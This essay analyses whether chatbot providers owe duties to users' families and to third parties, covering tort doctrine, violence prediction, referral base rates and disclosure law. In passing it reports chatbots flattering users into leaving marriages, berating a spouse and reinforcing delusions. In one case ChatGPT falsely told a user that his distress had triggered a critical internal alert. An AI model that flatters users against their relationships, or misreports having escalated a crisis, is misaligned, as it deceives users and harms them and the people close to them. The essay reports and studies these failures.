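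Judges applied this guidance more and more loosely, until Justice Eagleson (1989), in *Thing v. La Chusa*, turned it into requirements. The claimant must be a close relative. She must be present and know at the time that the event is injuring the victim, and her distress must be serious and go beyond what a stranger would feel. Maria Thing lost because she had neither seen nor heard the car hit her son, although she reached him while he lay unconscious in the road. Eagleson accepted that such lines are arbitrary and exclude people whose suffering is real. He drew them because anyone can foresee that an accident will distress the victim's family, so foreseeability sets almost no limit on liability, and he thought unlimited liability would be impossible to insure at an acceptable cost.

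Courts have since extended the idea of being present to people who witness an injury remotely. In a decision summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, a mother qualified because she watched a live camera feed on her phone as a care worker abused her disabled son. In *Downey v. City of Riverside*, Kruger (2024) considered a mother who was giving her daughter directions by phone when she heard the daughter's car crash. The mother could sue over the condition of the road even if she did not know at the time that it was partly to blame.

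None of this helps the wife. She may have watched her husband type every night, but he was not suffering an injury that the law recognises. A mother who watches her son become psychotic during weeks of chatbot use has a better argument, because the injury need not be sudden. Kruger describes an earlier case in which a mother could claim after watching her teenage son decline from pneumonia in a juvenile hall while staff ignored her pleas for a doctor. But the mother of a chatbot user would have to know at the time that the conversations were harming him. If she saw only that he was withdrawn, and found the chats after his death, her claim would probably fail.

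### The wrong diagnosis

The closest precedent for the marriage case is *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). There had been no trial, so Justice Mosk took the husband's allegations as true. After a routine examination, a Kaiser doctor wrongly told Valerie Molien that she had infectious syphilis. She received massive doses of penicillin she did not need, and the hospital told her to inform her husband, Stephen, so that he could be tested. His test was negative, but she suspected him of an affair, and the marriage broke down. He sued for his distress, the cost of counselling and the loss of his wife's company.

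Mosk held that the husband could sue, although he was not the patient and had no physical injury. Any doctor can predict that a diagnosis of syphilis will strain a marriage, and the hospital had shown that its conduct was "directed to him as well as to his wife" by sending for him. Mosk also abandoned the requirement of physical injury, because it allowed claims that came with a trivial injury, excluded serious claims that came without one, and encouraged people to exaggerate headaches and insomnia. He required serious distress instead, meaning more than a reasonable person could adequately cope with.

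Justice Clark, who had also dissented in *Tarasoff*, thought this opened the courts to claims for "hurt feelings" that no jury could measure. He cited an older survey of 301 claims for injuries from psychological causes, whose author found causation properly proved in only 55.

Stephen Molien's case resembles the marriage case in that a company gives one spouse a reason to think badly of the other, and the marriage ends. The wife's lawyer could argue that the result is just as predictable when a chatbot tells a married man that he deserves better. Her case would still be weaker than Molien's, because a blood test can disprove a diagnosis of syphilis, whereas "your wife is cold" is an opinion and might be a fair one.

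Later judges have removed most of the support *Molien* would give her. Panelli (1992), in *Burgess v. Superior Court (Gupta)*, wrote that nobody should rely on *Molien* for the idea that foreseeable distress is enough to create a duty, and limited its discussion of duty to the facts of that case. A "direct victim" now has to show that the defendant took on a duty to her, that the law imposed one, or that one arose from their relationship. Julia Burgess could show this because the obstetrician whose alleged negligence injured her baby was also her doctor. The mother in an earlier case, *Marlene F.*, could also sue because the therapist who molested her son was treating them both for family problems.

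In *Huggins v. Longs Drug Stores California, Inc.* (1993), the parents had no such relationship with the pharmacy. Its label listed five times the prescribed dose, so they unknowingly gave their infant an overdose. The California Supreme Court ruled against them five to two, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the majority feared more lawsuits and higher malpractice premiums.

If parents who followed a pharmacist's instructions and injured their own child have no claim for their distress, a wife who never used the chatbot is very unlikely to have one. She might succeed if she and her husband had both signed up for a relationship counselling app, because the provider would then have taken on both of them, as the therapist in *Marlene F.* did. Merely hearing the chatbot, without using it, would probably not be enough. Futurism obtained a recording of a woman who was driving with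 her wife and their two small children and asked ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about her marriage until it berated her wife.

Utah's rule in *Mower* does cover severe emotional distress, but only for falsely accused parents.

### Losing a spouse's company

Loss of consortium means losing a spouse's company, affection, sexual relationship and support because someone has injured the spouse. California recognised the claim for both husbands and wives in 1974, after a falling pipe paralysed a husband at work. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3920. Loss of Consortium (Noneconomic Damage)*, a standard jury instruction, requires a valid marriage at the time of the injury and a wrongful injury to the spouse.

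Mosk held in *Molien* that the injury can be psychological, because psychosis or chronic depression can damage a marriage as badly as paralysis. Lawyers still rely on this part of the decision. Daily Journal's *Loss of consortium in personal injury litigation* explains that the injury must be serious and disabling enough to suggest more than superficial or temporary damage to the marriage.

The wife's claim fails because her husband is not ill. He has fallen for a chatbot and left, and he may be happier. If the conversations had made him psychotic and the provider were liable to him for a defective design, she could claim for the loss of his company. She would not have to prove that the provider owed a separate duty to outsiders, the point on which most third parties are likely to lose. This is probably the most promising claim for spouses of people with serious AI-associated delusions.

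If two wives are equally lonely, only the one whose husband became ill has a claim, because the illness took away his ability to decide about his marriage. The result can look unfair, but the other husband made a decision that the law lets him make.

Children have weaker claims than spouses. In *Borer v. American Airlines* (1977), the California court refused to let nine children sue for the loss of their injured mother's care and company. It reasoned that the consequences of an injury spread without end and the law has to stop somewhere. Some other states, including Massachusetts and Washington, do allow such claims. California's wrongful death law compensates children for lost companionship if a parent dies, but they get nothing if the parent is alive and too deluded to look after them. Children's claims seem the best place to extend the law. A young child depends on a parent more than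 a spouse does, and requiring proof of the parent's illness would prevent the claim from being used to punish a parent for leaving.

### Suing whoever broke up the marriage

Alienation of affections is the only one of these claims designed for a case like the wife's. She would have to prove that she and her husband had a loving marriage and that the defendant's wrongful conduct destroyed it. The husband does not have to be injured, and his willingness to leave is no defence. The claim also does not require sex, and deserted spouses have sued interfering parents-in-law as well as lovers.

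Most American states have abolished the claim for alienation of affections, which lets a spouse sue a third party for damaging the marriage. They began doing so in the 1930s. The claim grew out of the idea that a husband owned his wife's services, and for a long time only husbands could sue. People used the threat of a scandalous trial to extort money, and little evidence showed that the lawsuits saved marriages. California abolished the claim in 1939, and England abolished its closest equivalent in 1970. About half a dozen American states still allow it, including North Carolina, Mississippi, South Dakota and Utah. North Carolina juries have sometimes awarded millions of dollars.

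LegalMatch, a legal marketing site, has raised the possibility of suing for alienation of affection in a discussion of affairs with chatbots, but no deserted spouse appears to have sued a provider on this ground. In North Carolina she could not sue a company, because a 2009 statute allows these suits only against a "natural person". In the other states that allow them, she would have to show that the provider's conduct was wrongful towards her marriage, even though nobody at the company may have known about the marriage. Evidence that managers had designed the chatbot to turn users against their partners would help her much more than evidence that they wanted people to keep chatting.

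A California judge would probably not let her bring the same complaint as a negligence claim. In *Smith v. Pust* (1993), a California appeal court rejected a suit by a man whose wife's therapist had slept with her. A wife whose husband flirts with a chatbot has a weaker grievance than that man did. Reviving the old claim would also make it available to an abusive husband whose wife had left him.

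### What a divorce court can do

The wife can recover some of her financial loss from her husband. A divorce court can divide their property and order him to support her and the children. This weakens the argument for making the provider replace his income, since he still earns it and has only stopped sharing it.

The court will usually take little interest in why he left. Every American state now offers some form of no-fault divorce, and a California judge does not decide who ruined the marriage. Some states still consider adultery, for instance when setting alimony, but adultery generally means sex with another person. LegalMatch calls criminal adultery laws "legal fossils" but notes that adultery remains a felony in Michigan, Wisconsin and Oklahoma.

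Lawyers are seeing chatbots in divorce cases. *AI Chatbot Emotional Affairs Are Emerging as a Real Factor in Divorce* (Jimenez, 2026) describes a podcast guest whose wife sent all her communication with him through ChatGPT before filing for divorce. It also cites Divorce-Online, a British company that calls chatbots a growing factor in divorce filings. The article and the company's figures both come from people who sell divorce services, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

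A judge has something more definite to consider when money is involved. Futurism reports that the divorce lawyer Rebecca Palmer is handling a case in which a spouse spent money on a chatbot and gave it bank account and Social Security numbers. A court can often adjust the division of property when one spouse has wasted shared assets, whether on a chatbot, an affair or gambling.

In a custody dispute, the judge asks what arrangement would be best for the children. A parent's conversations with a chatbot after the children are asleep are probably irrelevant to that question. The judge has reason for concern if the parent neglects the children for the chatbot, believes its claims that the other parent is dangerous, or uses it to humiliate the other parent in front of them. No published ruling appears to have depended on a parent's relationship with a chatbot, but judges can consider such a relationship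 under the ordinary test.

### Asbestos, a virus and the size of the household

In two cases, the California Supreme Court considered whether a business owes a duty to the families of workers it exposes to something harmful. One, *Kesner v. Superior Court of Alameda County* (2016), concerned people who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after relatives brought asbestos fibres home on their work clothes. The court unanimously recognised a duty, although most courts elsewhere had refused to, according to Cutting's *California's latest litigation invitation* (2017). It limited the duty to members of the worker's household, whose contact with the fibres was regular and close.

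Seven years later, in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.*, the court decided Corby Kuciemba's case against her husband's employer, a construction company. The company had allegedly broken a health order by moving workers who might have been exposed to COVID-19 onto her husband's worksite. He caught the virus there and infected her. Justice Corrigan agreed with her on several points. She needed no special relationship with the company, because its own conduct had allegedly created the risk. Her infection was foreseeable. Her claim was also her own rather than derivative, because she could prove it without showing that her husband was injured.

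She lost anyway, because every employer in California could face a claim over COVID-19 and the possible claimants numbered in the millions. By contrast, few companies had used asbestos and few relatives developed mesothelioma. A worker might also have caught the virus on a bus or in a shop, so courts would need long, expensive inquiries to dismiss even weak cases. Limiting the duty to households would not have solved the problem, since the virus can spread in minutes to people who live elsewhere.

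Like the asbestos companies, large chatbot providers are few, profit from their product, and know more about its risks than a user's family does. When a chatbot helps cause a physical attack on a relative, the claimants are likely to be few, and the chat log may show what the chatbot contributed. The father in the delusion case can therefore cite *Kesner* against a provider's warning of unlimited liability.

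The wife's loss is much more like a COVID-19 infection. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many of them have partners, and relationships often end for reasons that are hard to separate. The chat log would show what the chatbot told her husband, but not what the couple said to each other, so a court would have to examine the whole marriage in every case. Even *Kuciemba* concerned a physical illness, which is easier to prove than a loss of affection.

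Refusing the wife's claim leaves providers with little financial reason to avoid what may be the most common harm to families. But the same design that leads a chatbot to flatter a husband until he leaves his marriage can also make another user ill or dangerous, and liability for those injuries would give a provider some reason to change the design for everyone.

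## Whether dangerous users can be identified and warnings prevent harm

A duty to protect the former girlfriend in the violence case would do little good unless the provider can tell her attacker from other users who write furious messages about an ex, and warning her or calling the police makes an attack less likely. Most of the evidence on both points comes from psychiatry, where researchers have debated them since *Tarasoff*.

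### Forecasts by clinicians and checklists

Justices Mosk and Clark doubted that psychiatrists could reliably predict violence. Later research mostly supports them, although it shows that clinicians do better than chance. In a 1993 study, Charles Lidz and colleagues followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients whom staff had thought likely to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not raised that concern. The staff's predictions about women were no better than chance.

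Many hospitals now use structured tools, which replace part of the clinician's judgement with a fixed list of risk factors such as earlier violence and drug use. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled results for nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries. In the typical sample, 41% of the people marked as likely to offend violently went on to do so, compared with 9% of those marked as safe. According to The Learning Disabilities Elf, a blog that summarises research, the researchers concluded that such tools could "roughly classify individuals at the group level" but could not safely predict whether a particular person would offend.

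Newer research has reached similar conclusions. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. Most measured accuracy by the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen patient who later became violent a higher score than one who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The pooled AUCs for four widely used tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.72.

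Even those figures may overstate how accurate the tools are. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias. Only one study checked calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% went on to offend. Nearly all the studies relied on official records to count new offences, so if a patient rated low-risk beat his wife and nobody called the police, the prediction would have been counted as correct.

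A provider could not simply borrow one of these risk assessment tools. As *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* explains, a risk score is useful only if people with the same score become violent at similar rates in different populations. Research on sexual offending suggests they do not. Hospital staff also know a patient's diagnosis and criminal record, and can question him. An employee at OpenAI has only the user's account and what he typed, some of which may be fiction. But she may be able to see what he wrote an hour ago, which no hospital checklist records.

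### Signs scattered across a long conversation

People often reveal danger gradually, and professionals who look at one incident at a time can miss it. Britain's Home Office analysed official reviews of domestic killings and found six cases in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites that analysis and tests chatbots for a similar weakness.

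The Oxford researchers worked with three community mental health workers to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each one, a user asks for everyday help, such as answering a friend's message or cooking with pasta and an egg, and makes five worrying remarks. In half the tests the remarks came one at a time over 21 turns, and in the other half they all came in the last message. The mental health workers decided how firmly a good reply should point the user towards help, and their answer hardly changed when the remarks were spread out.

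Most of the chatbots met the workers' standard far less often when the remarks came one by one than when they came together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 59% of conversations to 3%, Grok 4.3 from 41% to 3%, DeepSeek V4 from 39% to 6%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 26% to 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

These results matter most for the delusion case, where the daughter mentioned her fears night after night but no single message would have alarmed a reader. They are weaker evidence about the violence case because the scripted users were in distress or danger themselves and threatened nobody. The researchers scored the chatbot's reply but did not test whether a provider's monitoring software would have alerted a reviewer. They tested the models without the memory, filters and instructions that a finished app adds, so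 ChatGPT might do better. It might also do worse, because real conversations can run for thousands of turns.

Earlier tests mostly concern suicide. In one described by Peart and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit suicidal statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another, which used simulated 15-turn conversations, GPT-4o referred to indirect signs of suicide risk in 8.3% of its replies and the newer GPT-5 in 41.7%. For danger to other people, the main published figure is still the 52% improvement that OpenAI itself reported without giving a starting rate.

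Experts may not agree on what a good response would be. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others put keeping the patient engaged first. Such disagreement would be a problem for a claimant who needs an expert to tell a jury what a competent provider does.

Software that scans a whole chat record can sometimes identify a harmful conversation. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had spent nearly a month persuading Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode, it told him that his distress had automatically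 triggered a critical internal alert, which Adler calls a false promise. A user or relative who read that message could easily believe that someone at the company had been alerted.

Human help can also fail to arrive even when the subject of a conversation is obvious. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on failures in a system that OpenAI built to bring in such help.

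### A hypothetical billion users

Lior supports a narrow duty but identifies two difficulties with it, first accuracy and then scale. Better software can only partly solve the problem they create together. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot, and that 1,000 of them will commit serious violence in the coming year and have given some sign of it in their conversations. The provider's software scans everyone once, catching 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 990 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, so about one in a thousand flagged users is dangerous.

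Employees then read every flagged conversation. They refer 95% of the dangerous users they review to the police, but only 1% of the harmless ones. The result is about 940 correct referrals and 10,000 false positives, or harmless users referred by mistake. Roughly 9% of the referrals are correct, and 60 dangerous users are not referred.

| Stage (hypothetical) | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
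|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | About 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Referred after human review | About 940 | About 10,000 | 9% |
| Referred, if reviewers pass on only 0.1% of harmless users | About 940 | About 1,000 | 48% |

In the last row, the only change is that reviewers wrongly refer one harmless user in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, and nearly half of the referrals are then correct. Making the software catch every dangerous user would barely help, because it would add only ten people to the 990 it already catches. When almost all users are harmless, the share of correct referrals depends far more on how rarely the provider suspects a harmless person.

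These assumptions are demanding by the standard of the tools psychiatrists use. In the studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, the best tools caught 80% of violent reoffenders, and the best at clearing harmless patients still wrongly flagged 15% of them. If one tool did both, about 42% of its warnings would be right among people leaving secure hospitals, about 12% of whom receive a new conviction for violence within two years. Among our billion users, it would flag 800 dangerous people and 150 million harmless ones, or one correct warning in about 190,000. A tool that seems adequate in a hospital can therefore be useless on a website, where dangerous people are much rarer, although chat software should wrongly flag far fewer people than this because most users never mention violence.

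Several of the assumptions are optimistic. If the software scanned everyone every week and its mistakes fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless users within a year, or 50 million people. The example also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, although a novelist's murder scene or the intrusive thoughts of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder could fool both. And it counts only dangerous people who reveal themselves in what they write, while monitoring will miss the many others who don't.

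The original calculation may assume too few dangerous users. The worldwide homicide rate is more than five per 100,000 people a year, so a billion users would probably include tens of thousands of people who kill someone in a given year. If 10,000 of them revealed something to the chatbot, the same scan and review would produce about 9,400 correct referrals, and there would still be 10,000 false ones.

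A 9% success rate is also better than it sounds, because a referred user in the example is about 86,000 times as likely to attack someone as the average user. An officer who knew that would have good reason to make discreet inquiries and check on the person the user had threatened, but not to arrest the user on the referral alone. Tobriner accepted some unnecessary warnings in *Tarasoff* for much the same reason. Still, police would receive referrals for about 10,000 harmless people, some of whom would be mentally ill, frightened or armed.

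A large company could afford to review the conversations. At ten minutes each, reviewing a million conversations would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly a hundred people. Ten minutes is enough to dismiss an obvious joke but probably too short to trace a delusion through months of messages.

### The few numbers that companies publish

Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the same table for ChatGPT. OpenAI says its process has an extra stage, in which staff investigate a limited subset of flagged cases against structured criteria. Rijo points out that when OpenAI announced its 200-odd police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, it did not say how many concerned specific people, how many led to charges, or how many conversations they came from.

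At that pace OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, compared with almost 11,000 in the example. It may be referring only the clearest threats, in which case more than 9% of its referrals could be correct, but it would also miss more attackers. Or it may see fewer threats than the example assumes.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, Peart and colleagues report. That is about 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. Very few of them will hurt a relative, but to find someone like the daughter in the delusion case, a cautious provider might have to review them all, reading some of the most private conversations on its service. It might also lack the staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it already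 has to review.

There is even less evidence about other companies. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two occasions within six weeks when Anthropic voluntarily reported a user to the police, one after alleged threats against its chief executive. Two cases on a consultant's blog cannot show how often Anthropic's staff decide to report someone, or how often they are right.

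OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. To judge accuracy, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those conversations human reviewers checked, how many users the company referred, and what the police found. They would also need a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed, to learn about attackers the reviewers missed.

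Even then, some successes would be hard to recognise. If the police visit a man and he never attacks anyone, they may have stopped him or he may have been harmless all along. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. He had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cites the case to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. It may be right, but it cannot show what would have happened to the boy without the referral.

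Staff can also fail to identify people who later die by suicide. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last appointment. The staff were not necessarily careless. When a service rates nearly everyone as low risk, most deaths can occur in that group even if each member's risk is small.

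### Did duty-to-warn laws increase homicide?

Clark predicted in 1976 that a duty to warn would cause more violence than it prevented. The economist Griffin Edwards tested that prediction against American homicide statistics in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). He estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by about 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people. In a state of ten million, that would mean about 40 extra deaths a year.

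He explained the method most fully in his dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011). States adopted their rules at different times, so he could compare each state's homicide rate before and after a change with the rates in states that had not changed their law in the same years. In simplified form, his model is:

h = αm + βd + controls + state effects + year effects

Here h is the logarithm of a state's homicide rate in a given year. The variable m equals 1 if the state had a mandatory duty that year and 0 otherwise, and d does the same for laws that merely allow a therapist to disclose a threat. The state effects account for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana having more murders than Vermont, and the year effects account for national rises and falls. His estimate of α was about 0.05, which corresponds to the 5% increase.

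Edwards largely shares Clark's explanation that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment and that therapists turn dangerous patients away. He adds that a therapist who fears being sued might avoid asking about violence. The study cannot separate these explanations because it contains no data on individual patients or therapists.

He also checked the result in several ways. It was similar whether courts or legislatures had created the duty. Homicide did not rise in the two years before a law, as it might have if states were reacting to a wave of killings. The laws showed almost no relationship with theft, robbery or manslaughter, so a general crime wave is an unlikely explanation. When he left out killings by strangers, whom a therapist could seldom have warned anyone about, the estimated effect grew by about seven percentage points.

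But the effect looks too large for the mechanism to explain. Edwards cites UK research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, patients would have had to commit about 50% more homicides to raise the total by 5%. He replies that the laws could also have affected people who stayed away from treatment. That is possible, but a great many potential killers would have had to know about a rule of negligence law.

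The timing of the laws is another reason for doubt, because many states adopted them between 1985 and 1991, just as crack cocaine was driving up murders in American cities. Edwards tried to control for this, but he had to combine cocaine arrests for the later years with drug-related deaths for the earlier ones. Crack reached cities at different times, so if a state got both crack and a new law in 1987, murders caused by crack could be wrongly attributed to the law. The robbery result is evidence against this explanation, since crack should have increased robberies too, but doesn't rule it out.

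Deciding which states had a duty is also difficult. Edwards counted Alabama, Georgia, Hawaii and North Carolina as likely mandatory states because their courts had suggested they would impose one, but a malpractice insurer still lists North Carolina as having no duty. His homicide data also begin in 1981, five years after *Tarasoff*, so California's adoption of the duty contributes nothing to his basic estimate.

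Economists have also become more suspicious of this method since 2014. When states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years, the model partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for late adopters, which can distort the result or even reverse it. Edwards's estimates were generally larger after a law's first two years than during them. Nobody appears to have published a replication using either the old methods or newer ones.

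Edwards recommended that states abolish the duty or make it discretionary. His results do not quite support the second option, because he found no clear effect of discretionary laws in either direction. The 5% is also a net figure, so some warnings may have saved lives even if the laws led to more deaths overall. The study is a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn makes people safer, but it is not strong enough evidence to tell a court that such laws cause deaths.

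Warnings can backfire in individual cases. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) notes that a therapist may think a warning would make the patient more dangerous. A man who learns that his former girlfriend has heard about his threats may feel betrayed and act sooner. A therapist who knows him can weigh that risk, but an AI provider's employee who has read a few of his chats can hardly do so.

### Whether people stop confiding

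Surveys of therapists offer some evidence that patients became more guarded after *Tarasoff*. Edwards's dissertation summarises the main ones. In 1978, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information.

These are therapists' impressions, and Edwards points out that people who want to escape a liability have a reason to exaggerate its harm. Readers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the evidence. Edwards cites a survey by Givelber and colleagues as showing that psychologists became 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital. The Washington Supreme Court, apparently relying on the same survey in *Volk*, read it as showing that commitments had not increased.

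Better evidence would come from patients, ideally from a study that told some of them about the limits of confidentiality and compared what they disclosed with what the others disclosed. In an experiment close to a chatbot user's situation, an animated character conducted screening interviews. People who believed the interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed sadness more intensely, than people who thought they were dealing with a person. Peart and colleagues cite the experiment to show that people may tell chatbots things they hide from one another. It also suggests that users might disclose less if a provider told them that an employee may read their messages and call the police.

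A duty meant to protect strangers would harm users who were never dangerous if the fear of a police visit drove them away from chatbots that were helping them. Peart and colleagues cite a British survey in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Almost a quarter of those users did so partly because they felt uncomfortable talking to friends or family. Two thirds found chatbots beneficial, and 20% said one had helped them avoid a possible crisis, although 9% said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

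The effect on dangerous users is less obvious. A violent patient who stops talking to his therapist loses treatment that might have calmed him. A violent user who stops talking to a chatbot may lose encouragement to see a doctor, as in the violence case, or he may lose help planning violence. In the second case, deterring him from confiding in the chatbot is a benefit, even though the provider loses its chance to notice him. Edwards's study does not show which happens more often, since it concerns people in treatment.

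### What mass reporting does to the police

American law already requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. The law does not require providers to search for the material, but most large companies do. The center received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, when companies could combine related reports into one.

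Police forces cannot investigate that many reports. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University's Internet Observatory interviewed people throughout the system and found officers overwhelmed by reports, many of which lacked basic information about the user or the file. Two reports could look alike when one would lead to a child still being abused and the other to nothing, and officers had no way to tell which to investigate first. Companies had little reason to report less, because the law penalises a provider that knowingly fails to report and largely protects one that reports too much.

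Innocent people have also been harmed. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment with a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company reported him and closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google would not restore the account, *The New York Times* later reported.

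This system has an easier task than predicting violence, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can match it against a database of known images with very few mistakes. A threatening message is at most evidence of violence that has not happened yet. If the police struggle to sort reports of illegal images, an equally large number of reports of threatening messages would probably be worse than useless, since the few urgent threats would be hard to find among messages from people who were only venting.

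Police have so far received few of these referrals. OpenAI makes 200 a quarter, and even the 11,000 in the hypothetical example would add little to the work of the world's police forces. The argument that reports would overload police is therefore weak against a duty that applies only after an employee has read a conversation and found the threat credible. It is strong against a law that punishes failing to report but not reporting carelessly, because companies afraid of punishment could start forwarding the million flags instead of the 11,000 cases that remain after review.

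Investigators need help with the reports they already get. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announced support for the officers who handle these cases and a new tool for detecting the material. Without that support, a better detection tool would mostly have given the officers more to read.

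## When a provider may disclose private conversations, and to whom

Even when a provider has found a dangerous user, the law may bar it from telling anyone. In the United States, this depends mainly on the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind.

### What the law permits

The Act generally prohibits the services it covers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. In an emergency, a provider may disclose contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to anyone requires disclosure without delay. The provider may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency, and the Act does not require it to do so.

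This exception would protect a provider that called the police in the violence case, but not one that called the former girlfriend, because she is not a government body. Summarizing the messages instead of quoting them would not help, since the Act's definition of contents includes a message's meaning. The provider could give her other account information, but learning only that her former boyfriend uses a chatbot would do her little good. So if the Act covers chatbots, a provider can usually warn her only through the police or with the user's consent. A court could hardly require the provider to warn her directly if federal law forbade it. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly about psychiatrists in *Thapar*.

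It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. It applies to services that let people send and receive messages, and to services that store or process customers' data. The first description fits chatbots poorly, because users write to the company's own software. Under the second, the Act protects contents only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes other than storage and processing, and many providers train their models on users' conversations. Stanford CIS (2026) discusses a warrant application in which an investigator apparently treated ChatGPT's prompts and responses as protected contents, without committing himself to either category. He may have copied his usual wording for email. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, which left the general question open.

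OpenAI already follows similar rules when the police ask it for conversations. Its policy on government requests for user data (OpenAI, 2026) requires a warrant for the content of conversations, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. OpenAI normally tells the user before it complies. If OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative, no judge reviews its suspicion first.

If the Act does not apply, a provider is freer to warn the former girlfriend, but also to disclose the conversations to other people. The main limits would then be the company's own promises, state privacy laws and consumer protection law.

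A different federal rule, made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to clinicians. They may disclose patient information if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, and the rule expressly includes the target. A psychiatrist may therefore telephone the target with this information, but the Stored Communications Act would not allow a chatbot provider to do the same.

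HIPAA covers health insurers, most clinicians and their contractors, but not a company that offers a general chatbot to the public. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Participants mistakenly believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected these conversations as they would those with a licensed therapist. A sample of 21 people recruited online can't establish how common this mistake is, but the mistake undermines the argument that users accept the risk of disclosure when they accept the terms of service.

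Canada's federal privacy law for businesses has a broader emergency exception. A company may disclose personal information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. That person could be the former girlfriend. The company must tell the user about the disclosure in writing without delay. This protects him against secret reporting but could alert a violent man before the police have found him.

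In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", including those of a third party. It also treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest. But conversations about a user's mental health get extra protection as health data, and the vital-interests ground covers such data only if the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An angry user who would refuse consent is still capable of giving it, so the provider would need another ground, such as a national law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as one.

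### Privilege and the woman with the "diary"

Confidentiality limits what a professional may volunteer, while privilege allows someone to keep a conversation out of court even when the other side demands it. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man shot dead by an Illinois police officer wanted the notes from the officer's counselling sessions with a licensed social worker. The US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not force the officer or the social worker to reveal their conversations, because effective therapy depends on trust.

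No comparable privilege protects a conversation with a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure. The case concerned the privilege for legal advice, but both reasons would also apply to someone who had used Claude as a therapist.

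Privilege can stop therapists from testifying against a patient even after a justified warning. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor, and one of them warned her. A federal appeals court held that the therapists could not testify about his threats at his criminal trial. The supervisor could be protected without using his therapy sessions to prosecute him. Other federal courts have been less protective of dangerous patients, but a chatbot user cannot claim this privilege at all.

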